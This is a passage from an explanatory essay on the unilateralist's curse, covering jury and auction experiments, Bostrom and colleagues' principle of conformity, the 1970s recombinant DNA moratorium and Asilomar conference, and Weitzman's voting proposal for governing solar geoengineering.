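People can behave roughly as these models predict without solving equations. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people a jury-like decision. Each person had private information about which of two states, representing guilt and innocence, was true. Some groups decided by majority and others needed unanimity to convict, and some could deliberate before voting.

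Under the unanimity rule, many participants voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence. Any one of them could have prevented the conviction, so they showed the kind of restraint that the curse calls for. The game-theoretic model explained individual votes well but was less accurate about the groups' decisions.

### Evidence from takeovers and auctions

Experiments on buying and bidding are less encouraging. Holt and Sherman (1994) had participants make an offer for a company without knowing its value. A computer played the owner, who knew the value and accepted any offer that matched or exceeded it. The company was worth one and a half times as much to the buyer as to the owner. Cohen and Li (2026) reanalysed the results in *Cursed Rationalizability*.

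In one version of the game, the company was worth between $1.50 and $6.00 to the owner, with every value equally likely. The average is $3.75 to the owner and about $5.63 to the buyer. The owner accepts an offer of $3.56 only if the company is worth no more than that to him. The companies a buyer gets at this price are worth only $3.80 to her on average, so her average profit is 23 cents, not the two dollars she might expect. The best offer is $3.00. Buyers who ignore what the owner's acceptance implies would be expected to offer $3.56, and the participants offered even more.

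Holt and Sherman included two other versions to check that people weren't just too eager to buy. When the company was worth between $0.50 and $1.00 to the owner, the best offer was $1.00, but buyers who ignored what acceptance implied would offer only $0.81, because they would overlook that a higher offer also brings in more valuable companies. Participants offered even less. In the last version, both ways of thinking led to an offer of $2.00, and participants' offers were broadly in line with this. Participants therefore erred in whichever direction the faulty reasoning led them, which a general eagerness to buy can't explain.

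Cohen and Li found the same mistake in an auction experiment that Avery and Kagel published in 1997. Two bidders each saw a number between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth the sum of the two numbers. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. Someone who saw a 1, the lowest possible number, should have bid 2, because if she won against a bidder using the same strategy, the other number had to be about 1 as well. A bidder who overlooked this would add the average number, 2.5, to her own and bid 3.5. According to the bidding pattern Avery and Kagel estimated, inexperienced participants who saw a 1 bid about 3.8, and experienced ones still bid about 3.3.

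Cohen and Li describe the error as a failure to connect what other people do with what they know. An actor may correctly predict that her colleagues will stay silent about a dangerous discovery, but not consider what their silence implies about the danger. In a similar experiment by Charness and Levin, people overbid even when there was no other player and they were only turning over a card. The error largely disappeared when the experimenters presented a simplified version as an explicit choice between lotteries. People seem to have trouble imagining the case in which their choice will matter, and spelling that case out helps. A would-be actor might therefore benefit from a question such as "If you knew that all your colleagues had considered this and decided against it, would you still go ahead?"

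Cohen and Li report that the winner's curse persists in the laboratory despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only with a great deal of practice. In one experiment, managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts in their work, did no better than students. The evidence from real markets is more favourable. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions, but those firms can practise, unlike most people with a dangerous discovery.

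The jury experiment and the bidding experiments differ in several ways, so they don't show exactly when people will allow for what others know. In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, which are closer to the unilateralist's curse, people usually acted too often. Together, these results suggest that people make some of the necessary correction but can't be relied on to make all of it.

### Whether only irrational actors are cursed

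According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, discussions of the curse often leave out that the actors in the original model are irrational. The post accepts Bostrom and colleagues' result, and their paper also discusses rational actors. The disagreement is about how much of the curse remains once actors reason well.

Rational actors can still suffer from the curse, and the post itself calls their performance "rather lousy". The post is right that a harmful initiative doesn't become certain as the number of rational actors grows, and that altruistic actors who understand their situation would not, in general, simply follow their own judgement. But in the example with 15 fully rational scientists, half of all papers are beneficial and the group publishes about 62% of all papers, which is more than it would publish if the scientists knew the truth. If they want to be 70% sure before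 publishing, the bias reverses and they publish only about 23%. Each scientist makes the best use of their own private signal but still lacks the information that the other 14 hold.

"Irrational" is also too harsh a word for many of the people the naive model describes. Rotblat could only guess at what other physicists had found, so he could have reasoned flawlessly and still got the correction badly wrong.

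## Handing the decision to a group

The 15 scientists did best when they voted. Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways for a group to share a decision, all meant to satisfy the *principle of conformity*. Under this principle, anyone acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation should "reduce [their] likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" to a level expected *ex ante*, before the outcome is known, to lift the curse. A policy lifts the curse if everyone in these situations following it would be expected to remove any excess or shortage of initiatives that the curse would otherwise cause.

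The principle of conformity applies equally to vetoes and to new initiatives. A country that is alone in opposing a Security Council resolution should become less ready to block it. Bostrom and colleagues don't specify how people should reach the right level of restraint. One way is to correct one's own estimate, as careful bidders do. Most of the others involve *moral deference*, which they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". People keep their own opinion of the initiative but let a group or procedure decide whether it goes ahead.

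### Pooling information

The most direct remedy is for everyone to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. If five actors in the model average their estimates, their errors partly cancel out, and the typical error of the average is less than half that of a single estimate. They also end up with the same estimate, so no one acts alone because theirs is more optimistic. In *Unilateralist*, a message to an online mailing list, Sandberg (2012) explained why sharing information is the best solution in theory. A perfectly rational person either uses new information or ignores it, so we wouldn't expect it to make their decisions worse. He added that pooling is less effective in practice.

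Actors can pool information only if they can find each other and talk, and if the information is safe to share. The airborne virus example fails the second condition, because telling every laboratory that might have made the same discovery would spread the secret. If the actors still disagree after talking, the most optimistic of them can still go ahead.

### Letting the tallest person decide

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate moral deference with a deliberately arbitrary rule. The tallest person able to carry out the initiative does so if and only if they think its value is positive, and everyone else holds back. The group needs to know only who is tallest. Height has nothing to do with optimism, so the tallest person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and the bias towards action disappears. With five actors, the chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead falls from 58%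 to 16%, the same as for one person deciding alone.

Letting the tallest member decide ignores the other four estimates and leaves the group unprotected if that member is biased or wrong. Bostrom and colleagues also think people would be very unlikely to accept the rule. The example is useful mainly because it shows that a rule can remove the curse without giving anyone a right to decide. The group doesn't have to find anyone wise for the rule to work, but nobody affected by the decision would think that being tall entitles a person to make it.

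### Using existing institutions

People are more likely to accept laws and customs they already follow. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest deferring to existing institutions whenever universal deference would lift the curse. Many laws require a democratic decision or give one body authority over a field, so the most optimistic person no longer decides. Informal conventions, such as an agreement among scientific journals to screen papers for dangerous information, can have the same effect.

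The institution has to cover everyone able to act. Many international matters have no relevant law, so the nation with the highest opinion of an initiative is the most likely to permit it. Good national institutions don't solve this problem. If each of twenty nations decides by a five-member vote that approves a harmful initiative only 3% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one nation approves is still about 46%. Institutions can also be biased, and then everyone who defers to them acts on the same bias.

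### Real and imagined votes

If no suitable institution exists, the actors can hold a majority vote. Each actor promotes a vote among those able to carry out the initiative, obeys the result and encourages the others to obey it. The outcome depends on the median estimate, the one in the middle, so one wildly optimistic person can't decide for everyone. Voting also reduces systematic bias if the members' biases are at least partly independent. People may be willing to accept voting because it is familiar.

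For a vote to work, the actors have to be able to communicate, and they all have to respect the result. Suppose one of five actors votes but will go ahead whatever the result if they personally favour the initiative. The chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead then rises from 3% to 17%, slightly higher than if one person had decided for everyone. With two such actors, it is 29%. Bostrom and colleagues add that majority voting has well-known problems, which might be a reason to prefer another voting procedure, and that the group must decide who should have a vote.

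For actors who can't communicate, Bostrom and colleagues suggest an imagined vote. Each actor goes ahead if and only if they judge that a majority of those able to act would be in favour. If everyone predicts the others' views perfectly, the result is the same as in a real vote. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how many others share their views, but they think the rule would still help as long as the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic.

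That condition is hard to meet. Suppose an actor has no evidence about her colleagues' views except her own estimate, and half of all initiatives are good. If her estimate is positive, the initiative is probably good, and her colleagues' estimates are probably positive too. She will therefore always predict that the majority agrees with her, and she will act as a naive actor would. An imagined vote helps only if she has separate evidence of what the others think, such as knowing that they considered the same step years ago and rejected it.

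Even with such evidence, people will sometimes misjudge each other. Suppose that each of five actors guesses each colleague's view correctly 80% of the time. Each goes ahead only if they favour the initiative and expect a majority to favour it. A harmful initiative then goes ahead about 20% of the time, because one optimist who wrongly expects a majority is enough.

The table compares the rules for five actors with independent errors. The harmful initiative is worth −1 and the beneficial one +1. The figures are calculations from the model and do not appear in Bostrom and colleagues' paper.

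| How the five decide | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Beneficial initiative missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| Imagined vote, with guesses 80% accurate | 20% | 1% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 1% |

Bostrom and colleagues expect the best norm to be some combination of these rules, depending on which laws already exist and how easily people can communicate. They also think that people with different moral theories could accept such a norm. Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, might treat it as a real moral principle, while others might treat it as a practical guide to promoting the common good.

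### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Bostrom and colleagues' example of a group creating its own procedure comes from research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning in 1971 to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He would then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned him to object. Berg asked other scientists for their views and postponed the *E. coli* step.

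Soon many other people could do similar work. At a conference in June 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it much easier to join pieces of DNA. The participants still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge. In April 1974 he met for a day with six scientists he had chosen. Their report, published that July with eleven signatures, asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to the DNA of other viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria.

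Eleven people asked for the moratorium, and other American microbiologists complied. Bostrom and colleagues describe this less accurately, writing that a large group of American microbiologists agreed to it. Even the list of signatures involved some bargaining. According to one account that Fredrickson repeats, Stanley Cohen, who worked on plasmids, learned that the committee had included no plasmid experts and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's letter.

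Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many were dismayed by it. Both helped organise the scientists' response, so they are not neutral witnesses, but Fredrickson's more detailed history mentions no violations. Public funding probably made compliance easier. In France, for example, the body that reviewed research grants imposed a similar pause that summer.

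### The Asilomar conference

The moratorium gave scientists time to decide what to do next. In February 1975, about 150 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, roughly 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries. Berg had the final say over the invitations. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting was over.

The conference began with panels of specialists presenting draft rules, which the other participants criticised. The panel on animal viruses thought that most experiments could go ahead under existing safety guidelines for moderate-risk tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report saying that experiments with animal virus DNA should wait until scientists had developed safer carriers for it. The next day, the panel unanimously endorsed using both secure laboratories and weakened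 organisms that could not survive outside them. Lewis had argued against his colleagues' view without acting against it, and they had moved towards his position.

The final decision was more hurried. The organisers spent the last night writing a statement, and the participants discussed it the next morning with a noon deadline. They agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with appropriate safeguards. In the final show of hands, only four or five people opposed the statement as a whole. One was Cohen, who objected that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Another was James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for the moratorium but now wanted it to end without detailed restrictions like those the plasmid panel had proposed.

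A lopsided vote like this can exaggerate how far people agree. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist and one of the meeting's sharpest critics, later said he had voted in favour because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues. The evening before the vote, lawyers had warned the scientists about their legal liability and about government regulation. According to Fredrickson, this made them more determined to unite and finish what they had begun. The result therefore partly reflected the scientists' wish to keep control of the rules, as well as their judgement of the danger.

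The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, adopted the conference statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, show that the European Molecular Biology Organization played a key role in issuing guidelines on both sides of the ocean. The procedure therefore reached well beyond the United States.

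By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, scientists had carried out millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health, and most recombinant DNA work was unregulated. The people who had thought the research safe from the start were right, but this doesn't mean that the moratorium was unreasonable. Under the principle of conformity, the test of a policy is what people could know beforehand, and Fredrickson likewise argues that hindsight should not count in judging the conference. The organisers' approach also left room for correction, because governments could relax strict rules as knowledge improved, but nobody could have recalled a dangerous organism.

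The moratorium worked well as an answer to the curse, because a single confident laboratory no longer decided for everyone. It is less clear that the scientists had the right to decide. Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, wrote to the conference that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later criticised the choice of participants, the unclear decision process, the lack of public involvement and the control of dissent. He accepted that opening up the meeting would have risked losing control of the issues.

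Some of the scientists recognised that outsiders would bear the risk. At a meeting in 1973, a Yale researcher suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for progress against cancer. Watson replied that the dead could easily be people unconnected to the experiments. But the scientists also had reasons not to involve outsiders. *Trust in Science*, a paper on the proposed ban on heritable changes to human genes, quotes Berg's later admission that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

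The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference deliberately left out ethical and legal questions, because time was short and they thought most applications were still too far off. An earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973 had touched on the social and ethical implications of genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Critics also complained that the 1975 conference ignored biological warfare, which governments were handling separately. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after the conference, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts this treaty between states with a meeting organised by individual scientists.

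The narrow agenda made agreement easier, since nearly everyone present wanted the research to continue safely. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubts that the same method would work for disputes over issues such as embryonic stem cell research, where people have conflicting economic interests and deeply held values. He thinks compromise on such questions may be possible only through politics and majority rule. A vote can still decide those cases, but its result is not simply a better estimate of something everyone wants.

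### Where institutions are missing

In his 2016 response, Armstrong accepts the argument but doubts that people need to apply it in every unilateralist situation. Societies have often adapted their institutions to prevent past problems from recurring. Many institutions can also produce good results without their members reasoning well, because people with opposing biases compete with or check each other, as in courts, politics, markets and universities.

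Armstrong gives the example of an entrepreneur whose idea most people consider worthless. Most people are usually right, so the curse correctly implies that the business will probably fail. But a market economy depends on people trying such ideas, and the attempt can benefit society. If everyone deferred to majority opinion about new products, fewer businesses would fail, but some very useful ones would never start.

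Armstrong concludes that the curse matters most for tail risks, weakly regulated areas and new technologies. Societies are badly prepared for rare disasters because people have little experience of them. He mentions experiments on dangerous flu viruses, where researchers relied on ordinary safety reviews that weren't designed for extreme risks. In weakly regulated areas, nobody else may catch a mistake. His example is leaded petrol, which companies introduced in the 1920s, when governments were poorly equipped to control pollution. This illustrates missing safeguards better than it illustrates the curse, because he doesn't mention other companies that had considered the product and held back.

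Regulators are usually slow to act on new technologies. Armstrong thinks that large technology companies should be particularly careful, because they can give a product to huge numbers of people at once. If the product is popular but harms some of the population, governments are unlikely to ban it afterwards. A small company's product is easier to regulate later, so the company has less need to worry about the curse. He gives future artificial intelligence as an example that meets all three conditions.

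In 1974, recombinant DNA was also a new technique with no specific rules, and scientists feared a small chance of a very serious accident. Armstrong's answer therefore implies that where the curse is most dangerous, people can't use the easiest remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose, which is to defer to existing institutions. They have to create a procedure, as the biologists did, or rely on less dependable methods such as imagining a vote.

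### Ellsberg and Galileo

Bostrom and colleagues admit it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if people in the past had followed their principle. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably did not think a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would apparently have had to keep the documents secret.

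They reply that he could have imagined a larger vote. Many Americans, and opponents of the war elsewhere, might have supported the leak if they had known what the documents contained. This avoids the unwelcome conclusion, but it also makes the rule much easier to bend, because someone who wants to act can usually think of a group that would approve. Without an independent reason for choosing one group over another, the imagined vote will not restrain the people who most need restraint.

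A comment under *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds that many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in the actions the papers revealed. If officials stayed silent to protect themselves, their silence was poor evidence that a leak would be harmful, and Ellsberg could discount it without claiming to be wiser than they were. He could also discount the silence of officials who privately approved of a leak but feared prison.

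In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues also discussed Galileo. The principle seemed to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped investigating and promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun. They called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". In a note, they suggested that Galileo may not have been in a true unilateralist situation, because it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did and whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. The published version leaves Galileo out but keeps the general objection.

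*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds more heroes to the list, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm. Neither case is strong evidence against the principle. Other people failed to help Schindler out of fear or hostility, so their inaction gave him no evidence about whether rescuing people was good. Petrov would almost certainly have won a vote among the people whom a nuclear war would have killed.

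Semmelweis is a better example for the objection, since the doctors who rejected his advice on hand-washing presumably also wanted their patients to live. But doctors could try washing their hands and stop if it didn't help. His case supports freedom to experiment when a mistake would do little harm, but it gives much less support to acting alone when a mistake would be permanent.

The post accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, require particular caution, but argues that the dangers there are already widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. The cases of Rotblat and *The Progressive* count against this, since both involved nuclear weapons and well-meaning people. The post is more persuasive in arguing that people who oppose an initiative should give specific reasons, because the curse is a reason to doubt an optimist's estimate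 but can't show that a particular initiative is harmful.

### Whether the past is a fair test

The historical record may make dissenters look more successful than they were, since people tend to remember the ones who succeeded. Bostrom and colleagues can't show how large this effect is, because nobody has a complete list of the initiatives people tried against their peers' wishes.

Their working paper also considers the possibility that humanity was lucky. A win doesn't make an overconfident gambler's bet sensible. Bostrom and colleagues argue that humanity's luck could have lasted for centuries if the bets were connected rather than independent. If the benefits of most discoveries depended on whether science and innovation as a whole turned out well, thousands of people were in effect sharing a single bet, which could easily succeed even at poor odds.

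The published paper drops the luck explanation and relies on the idea that the curse offset other pressures against acting alone. If the good results came from luck, there is no reason not to adopt the principle now, but if they came from two biases cancelling each other out, removing only one could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. They would prefer to remove both biases together, but they don't explain how.

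They suggest that the pressure to conform has weakened in science since the Enlightenment. Scientists now win prizes and honours for being original and first, so little may be left to offset the curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disagrees, and points out that institutions still punish dissenters by withholding money, praise and promotion. Neither side offers measurements, and both could be right about different kinds of behaviour. For example, a scientist may find it hard to challenge a popular theory and still be under great pressure to publish a striking result first.

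The history of recombinant DNA fits this mixed picture. In 1971, before the moratorium, Lewis was reluctant to share some unusual viruses unless other laboratories agreed to take precautions. Fredrickson writes that Watson, who wanted samples for his laboratory, listed ways to force Lewis to provide them. Lewis supplied them the following month. He was under pressure to hand over the viruses quickly, so conformity, like the curse, made sharing more likely. At Asilomar four years later, scientists were under pressure to support the group's restrictions. We can't tell whether a particular group needs the principle from a general claim that scientists have become more or less conformist.

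Bostrom and colleagues argue that there is a case for following the principle in any unilateralist situation, but that this case is decisive only where the bias from the curse is greater than the pressures against acting alone.

### Majorities that share one source

The slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" is meant to preserve the benefits of dissent. If people adopt the majority's opinion as well as obeying its decision, the group loses the independent judgements that made its vote worth following. Another comment under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* similarly recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

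The same comment explains how an apparent majority can mislead. Suppose 90% of a population follow one religion and take their opinion on some question from the same guru. The other 10% follow many different gods and gurus, and all think this guru is wrong. On a simple count, anyone who acts against the guru's opinion acts against the wishes of the majority. But the 90% have only repeated one person's judgement, while the agreement among the other 10% comes from many separate sources.

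Suppose 90 people in a group of 100 follow the same single opinion in favour of an initiative, while the other ten judge it independently and oppose it. If each independent opinion is right 75% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are almost 20,000 to 1 that the ten are right. Even if the ten relied on only three separate sources, the odds would be 9 to 1 in their favour. In both cases, a majority vote would approve the initiative by 90 to 10.

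Someone who finds that most colleagues oppose an initiative should therefore ask how they reached their view. Five virologists who ran separate risk assessments provide much more evidence than fifty who read the same editorial. The answer can also strengthen the case for restraint, since an initiative's supporters may all have relied on one source too. But a confident dissenter can easily persuade himself that everyone who disagrees is just repeating others, so he needs evidence of where their opinions came from.

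Separating thought from action also works better for some initiatives than for others. A government can argue for years for cooling the climate without releasing any particles, and a biologist in 1974 could criticise the moratorium while obeying it. Galileo could not have followed the slogan so easily. The Church wanted him to stop promoting his theory, so complying would have meant keeping his defiance to himself.

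## When actors want different things

The model in the 2016 paper assumes that an initiative has the same true value for everyone, so people disagree only because some of them have misjudged it. Solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, doesn't fit this assumption well, because cooling that saves crops in one country may weaken the rains in another. If one of Bostrom and colleagues' twenty nations releases sulphates against the wishes of the rest, it may have overestimated the benefits, or all twenty may have correctly judged their own interests because that nation will gain and the others will lose.

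### Disagreement without error

The most eager actor decides the outcome, whether actors disagree because they misjudge an initiative or because they want different things. Suppose that each of five nations knows exactly how a cooling programme would affect it, and that the effects vary around an average of −1, with the same bell curve as the errors in the earlier model. The chance that at least one nation would gain, and therefore goes ahead, is 58%, the same as when five well-meaning actors misjudge an initiative worth −1. Averaging those actors' estimates cut the risk to about 1%, but sharing information would leave the nations' risk at 58%, because they have no errors to correct.

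When actors want different things, other people's restraint is also weaker evidence that acting would be a mistake. A virologist whose colleagues all refuse to publish a result has reason to think it dangerous, but a nation whose neighbours refuse to cool the planet learns mainly that cooling would be bad for those neighbours. Similarly, the winner of an auction for an oil lease has reason to worry that they overpaid, but someone who outbids others for a painting because she likes it more hasn't made a mistake.

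This can happen even if nobody is selfish. Two governments could care equally about everyone, agree on every forecast, and still disagree about whether preventing deaths from heat in one region justifies a higher risk of drought in another. Even if moral questions have correct answers and one of the governments is mistaken, no measurement would show which one, so the group couldn't check whether its average opinion was closer to the truth than its most extreme one.

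Real disputes usually involve both error and conflicting interests, so better information can still settle part of them. If research showed that a programme would ruin the harvests of the country proposing it, that country would probably drop the idea. If the research showed that the country would gain more than it had thought, it would be keener to act, whatever the effect on everyone else.

### Free drivers

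The economist Martin Weitzman (2015) modelled this kind of conflict in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to be a *free rider* and leave the work to others, and too little gets done. With solar geoengineering, the problem is that one country may do too much. Weitzman cites a rough cost of eight billion dollars a year and thinks any determined country with a medium-sized economy could pay for it alone. He calls a country that does so a *free driver*.

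In the model, each country has a preferred level of cooling, and its people are worse off if the actual level is higher or lower. Each person loses λ for every unit of excess cooling and 1 − λ for every missing unit, where λ is between 0 and 1 and is the same for everyone. Weitzman assumes that λ is above one half because he thinks too much geoengineering is likely to be more dangerous than too little, though he accepts that the reverse could be true in some scenarios.

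In the model, cooling is free and no country can undo another's. Any country that wants more cooling adds it, so the total rises to the highest level that any country prefers. Every country that prefers less gets more than it wants.

### An example with three countries

Suppose country A has 22 million people and wants no cooling, B has 48 million and wants one degree, and C has 30 million and wants two degrees. If nobody stops C, it cools the planet by two degrees.

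Weitzman judges the result by adding up everyone's losses. Suppose a degree too much is three times as bad as a degree too little, so λ is 3/4. With two degrees of cooling, each person in A loses 1.5 and each person in B loses 0.75. The total loss, in millions, is 22 × 1.5 + 48 × 0.75 = 69. The total is 24 with one degree and 27 with no cooling, so one degree is best.

The table shows how the totals change with different views about which mistake is worse.

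| Cooling | Too much is 3 times as bad | Too much is 4 times as bad | Too little is 3 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 21.6 | 81 |
| One degree | 24 | 23.6 | 28 |
| Two degrees | 69 | 73.6 | 23 |

The best level of cooling is one degree in the first column, none in the second and two degrees in the third. The countries want the same things throughout, and C always cools by two degrees if left alone. Whether this is too much depends on λ, and people can't work out what λ should be from any climate forecast.

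The answer also depends on how to count the people affected. If λ is 3/4 and the three countries have equal weight regardless of population, the best amount of cooling is zero rather than one degree. In the 2016 model, "too often" means more often than people would act if they knew the initiative's true value. When interests differ, people have to agree on how to compare one person's loss with another's before they can say that anyone has acted too often.

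### A three-quarters majority

Weitzman proposes an international assembly in which countries might have votes in proportion to their populations. If the threshold for increasing the level of cooling were set at three-quarters of the votes, one-quarter would be enough to reduce it.

In the example, B and C together have 78% of the votes, so they can raise the level of cooling from zero to one degree. C has only 30% and can't raise it to two alone. A has 22%, just short of what it needs to bring the level back to zero. If C has already cooled the planet by two degrees, A and B can vote to reduce the cooling to one. The assembly therefore settles on one degree whatever the starting level.

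A small increase in cooling shows why the rule works. Everyone who already has enough loses λ for each extra unit, and everyone who wants more gains 1 − λ. If λ is 3/4, each opponent loses three times as much as each supporter gains, so the increase reduces total losses only if supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one, that is, if they have more than three-quarters of the votes. Weitzman proves that, in general, total losses are lowest at the level that wins when raising cooling requires a share λ of the votes and lowering it requires a share 1 − λ. Ordinary majority voting is best when too much and too little are equally bad.

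Countries also can't get their way by exaggerating. C's votes count only as votes for more cooling, however much more it claims to want. Averaging lacks this advantage, though it was the best method when everyone shared a goal. If the countries averaged their preferred levels, weighted by population, honest answers would give 1.08 degrees. C could raise the average to 1.98, almost exactly what it actually wants, by claiming to want five degrees.

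Weitzman calls his choice of three-quarters somewhat arbitrary and says that a more cautious person might prefer four-fifths. In the example, a four-fifths threshold would mean no cooling, because B and C would be two percentage points short. He thinks countries would ideally agree on the figure well before geoengineering became a real threat, when they might not yet know which side they would be on.

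He admits that the proposal is almost surely naive. Countries have rarely agreed to be bound by international votes, and he has no good answer to why they would join this one. In the example, C does better by staying out. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding a nation that would ignore the result might be fair, since that nation isn't giving up any freedom, and might encourage nations to comply. But exclusion is a weak threat against a country that can get what it wants without the others.

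Bostrom and colleagues also point out that letting only capable actors vote tilts the result towards supporters of geoengineering, because it leaves out countries that may have judged it a bad idea and so never developed the means. Weitzman's assembly avoids this by including every country. Cooling is also so cheap that the assembly, unlike negotiations on emissions, doesn't first have to settle who pays.

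Another weakness of the rule is that it takes no account of how long the cooling has lasted. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a physicist at Oxford, warns in La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global* that stopping a programme could bring sudden and catastrophic warming within a few years. A quarter of the voters could therefore do great harm by ending one abruptly. The assembly would need to limit how fast the level could fall, as well as who can lower it.

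### A laboratory test

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the free-driver prediction with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students worked in teams of two. Their instructions called the task "production" and never mentioned the climate. In each round, a team received 150 units of play money and could produce up to 15 units of output, each costing 4 units of the money. Each team had an ideal level for its group's total output, either 2, 6 or 10, and lost 10 units of money for every unit the total was above or below that level.

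The teams knew all the costs and everyone's ideal, and chance played no part in the results. So mistaken estimates like those in the 2016 model couldn't have caused any excess production.

The teams played ten rounds in pairs and then fifteen in groups of six, with two teams for each ideal. A group of six earned the most if its total output was 6, but the average was 9.8, almost exactly what the two most eager teams wanted. Those two teams produced 86% of the output and earned about 65% more than the teams that wanted the least. Overall, the groups earned 82% of the maximum.

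However, a group that produced nothing would have earned only 75% of the maximum, so free driving was better than inaction in this game. This is because producing too much was as bad as producing too little. If producing too much were three times as bad, as Weitzman proposes, the best total would be 2, and producing nothing would be better than producing 10. The experiment is good evidence that the most eager teams determine the outcome, but the harm they do depends on the payoffs the experimenters chose.

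In half of the sessions, teams could also pay to cancel other teams' production, as a country might release heat-trapping particles to offset another country's cooling. In groups of six, the average total fell to 5.97, close to the ideal compromise of 6. But the total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. It was zero or lower in about 23% of rounds and 15 or higher in about 16%. The groups earned 34% of the maximum, half of what the theory predicted and less than half of what they would have earned by producing nothing.

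About a third of this loss came from teams paying to cancel each other's efforts, and the rest from swings in the total. The eager teams' average earnings per round fell to 23, from 115 when nobody could undo their work. Letting other teams undo it stopped the eager teams from dominating the group, but average earnings also fell for the teams that wanted the least production, from 70 to 33.

Teams couldn't talk to or bargain with one another, and Abatayo and colleagues think communication would probably have improved the results. They also tested versions with treaties and payments between teams, but left those results for a separate paper.

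### Whether a country would act alone

*Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* (Horton, 2011) argues that the fear of one country cooling the planet alone is largely misplaced. In a message to an online discussion group, Horton wrote that an intervention's success would depend on other countries' own climate engineering, on global efforts to cut emissions, and above all on other countries not using countermeasures. A government that wants two degrees of cooling can't count on getting it if a rival can warm the planet again. Horton therefore expects a "logic of multilateralism", in which a country that wants cooling must seek other countries' agreement.

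A programme would also have to continue for years, because the particles soon fall out of the air. It would be hard to hide, and other countries could threaten or attack its aircraft and bases. Far more actors could therefore pay for a programme than could keep it going against serious opposition. This strengthens Armstrong's doubt that a single city would ever try.

Weitzman and Horton disagree partly about countermeasures. Weitzman assumes they are difficult, so the most eager country gets its way. Horton expects other countries to be able to use them, so an eager country has good reason to negotiate first. In the Bologna experiment, the possibility of countermeasures didn't discourage eager teams from producing, and everyone ended up poorer. This is evidence against relying on countermeasures alone to deter eager countries, but not against Horton's view of diplomacy, since the teams couldn't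 negotiate.

Negotiation also doesn't guarantee that everyone affected will have a say. Armstrong describes international talks as continuing until every powerful party at least grudgingly accepts the result and the weaker objectors "are few and overruled". If major powers settled on a level of cooling this way, the decision wouldn't be unilateral, but it would still be imposed on a small country that lost its monsoon.

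*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Harvard's Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the earth's temperature. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), however, argues that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage, while governance lags behind. Both could be right, since governments may compete to develop a technology that none of them would dare to use alone.

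If Horton is right, too much fear of unilateral action also does harm. He writes that this fear has discouraged field trials and contributed to moratoria under the treaties on ocean dumping and biological diversity. The world could then know too little about geoengineering when it has to decide whether to use it.

### Balloons and private companies

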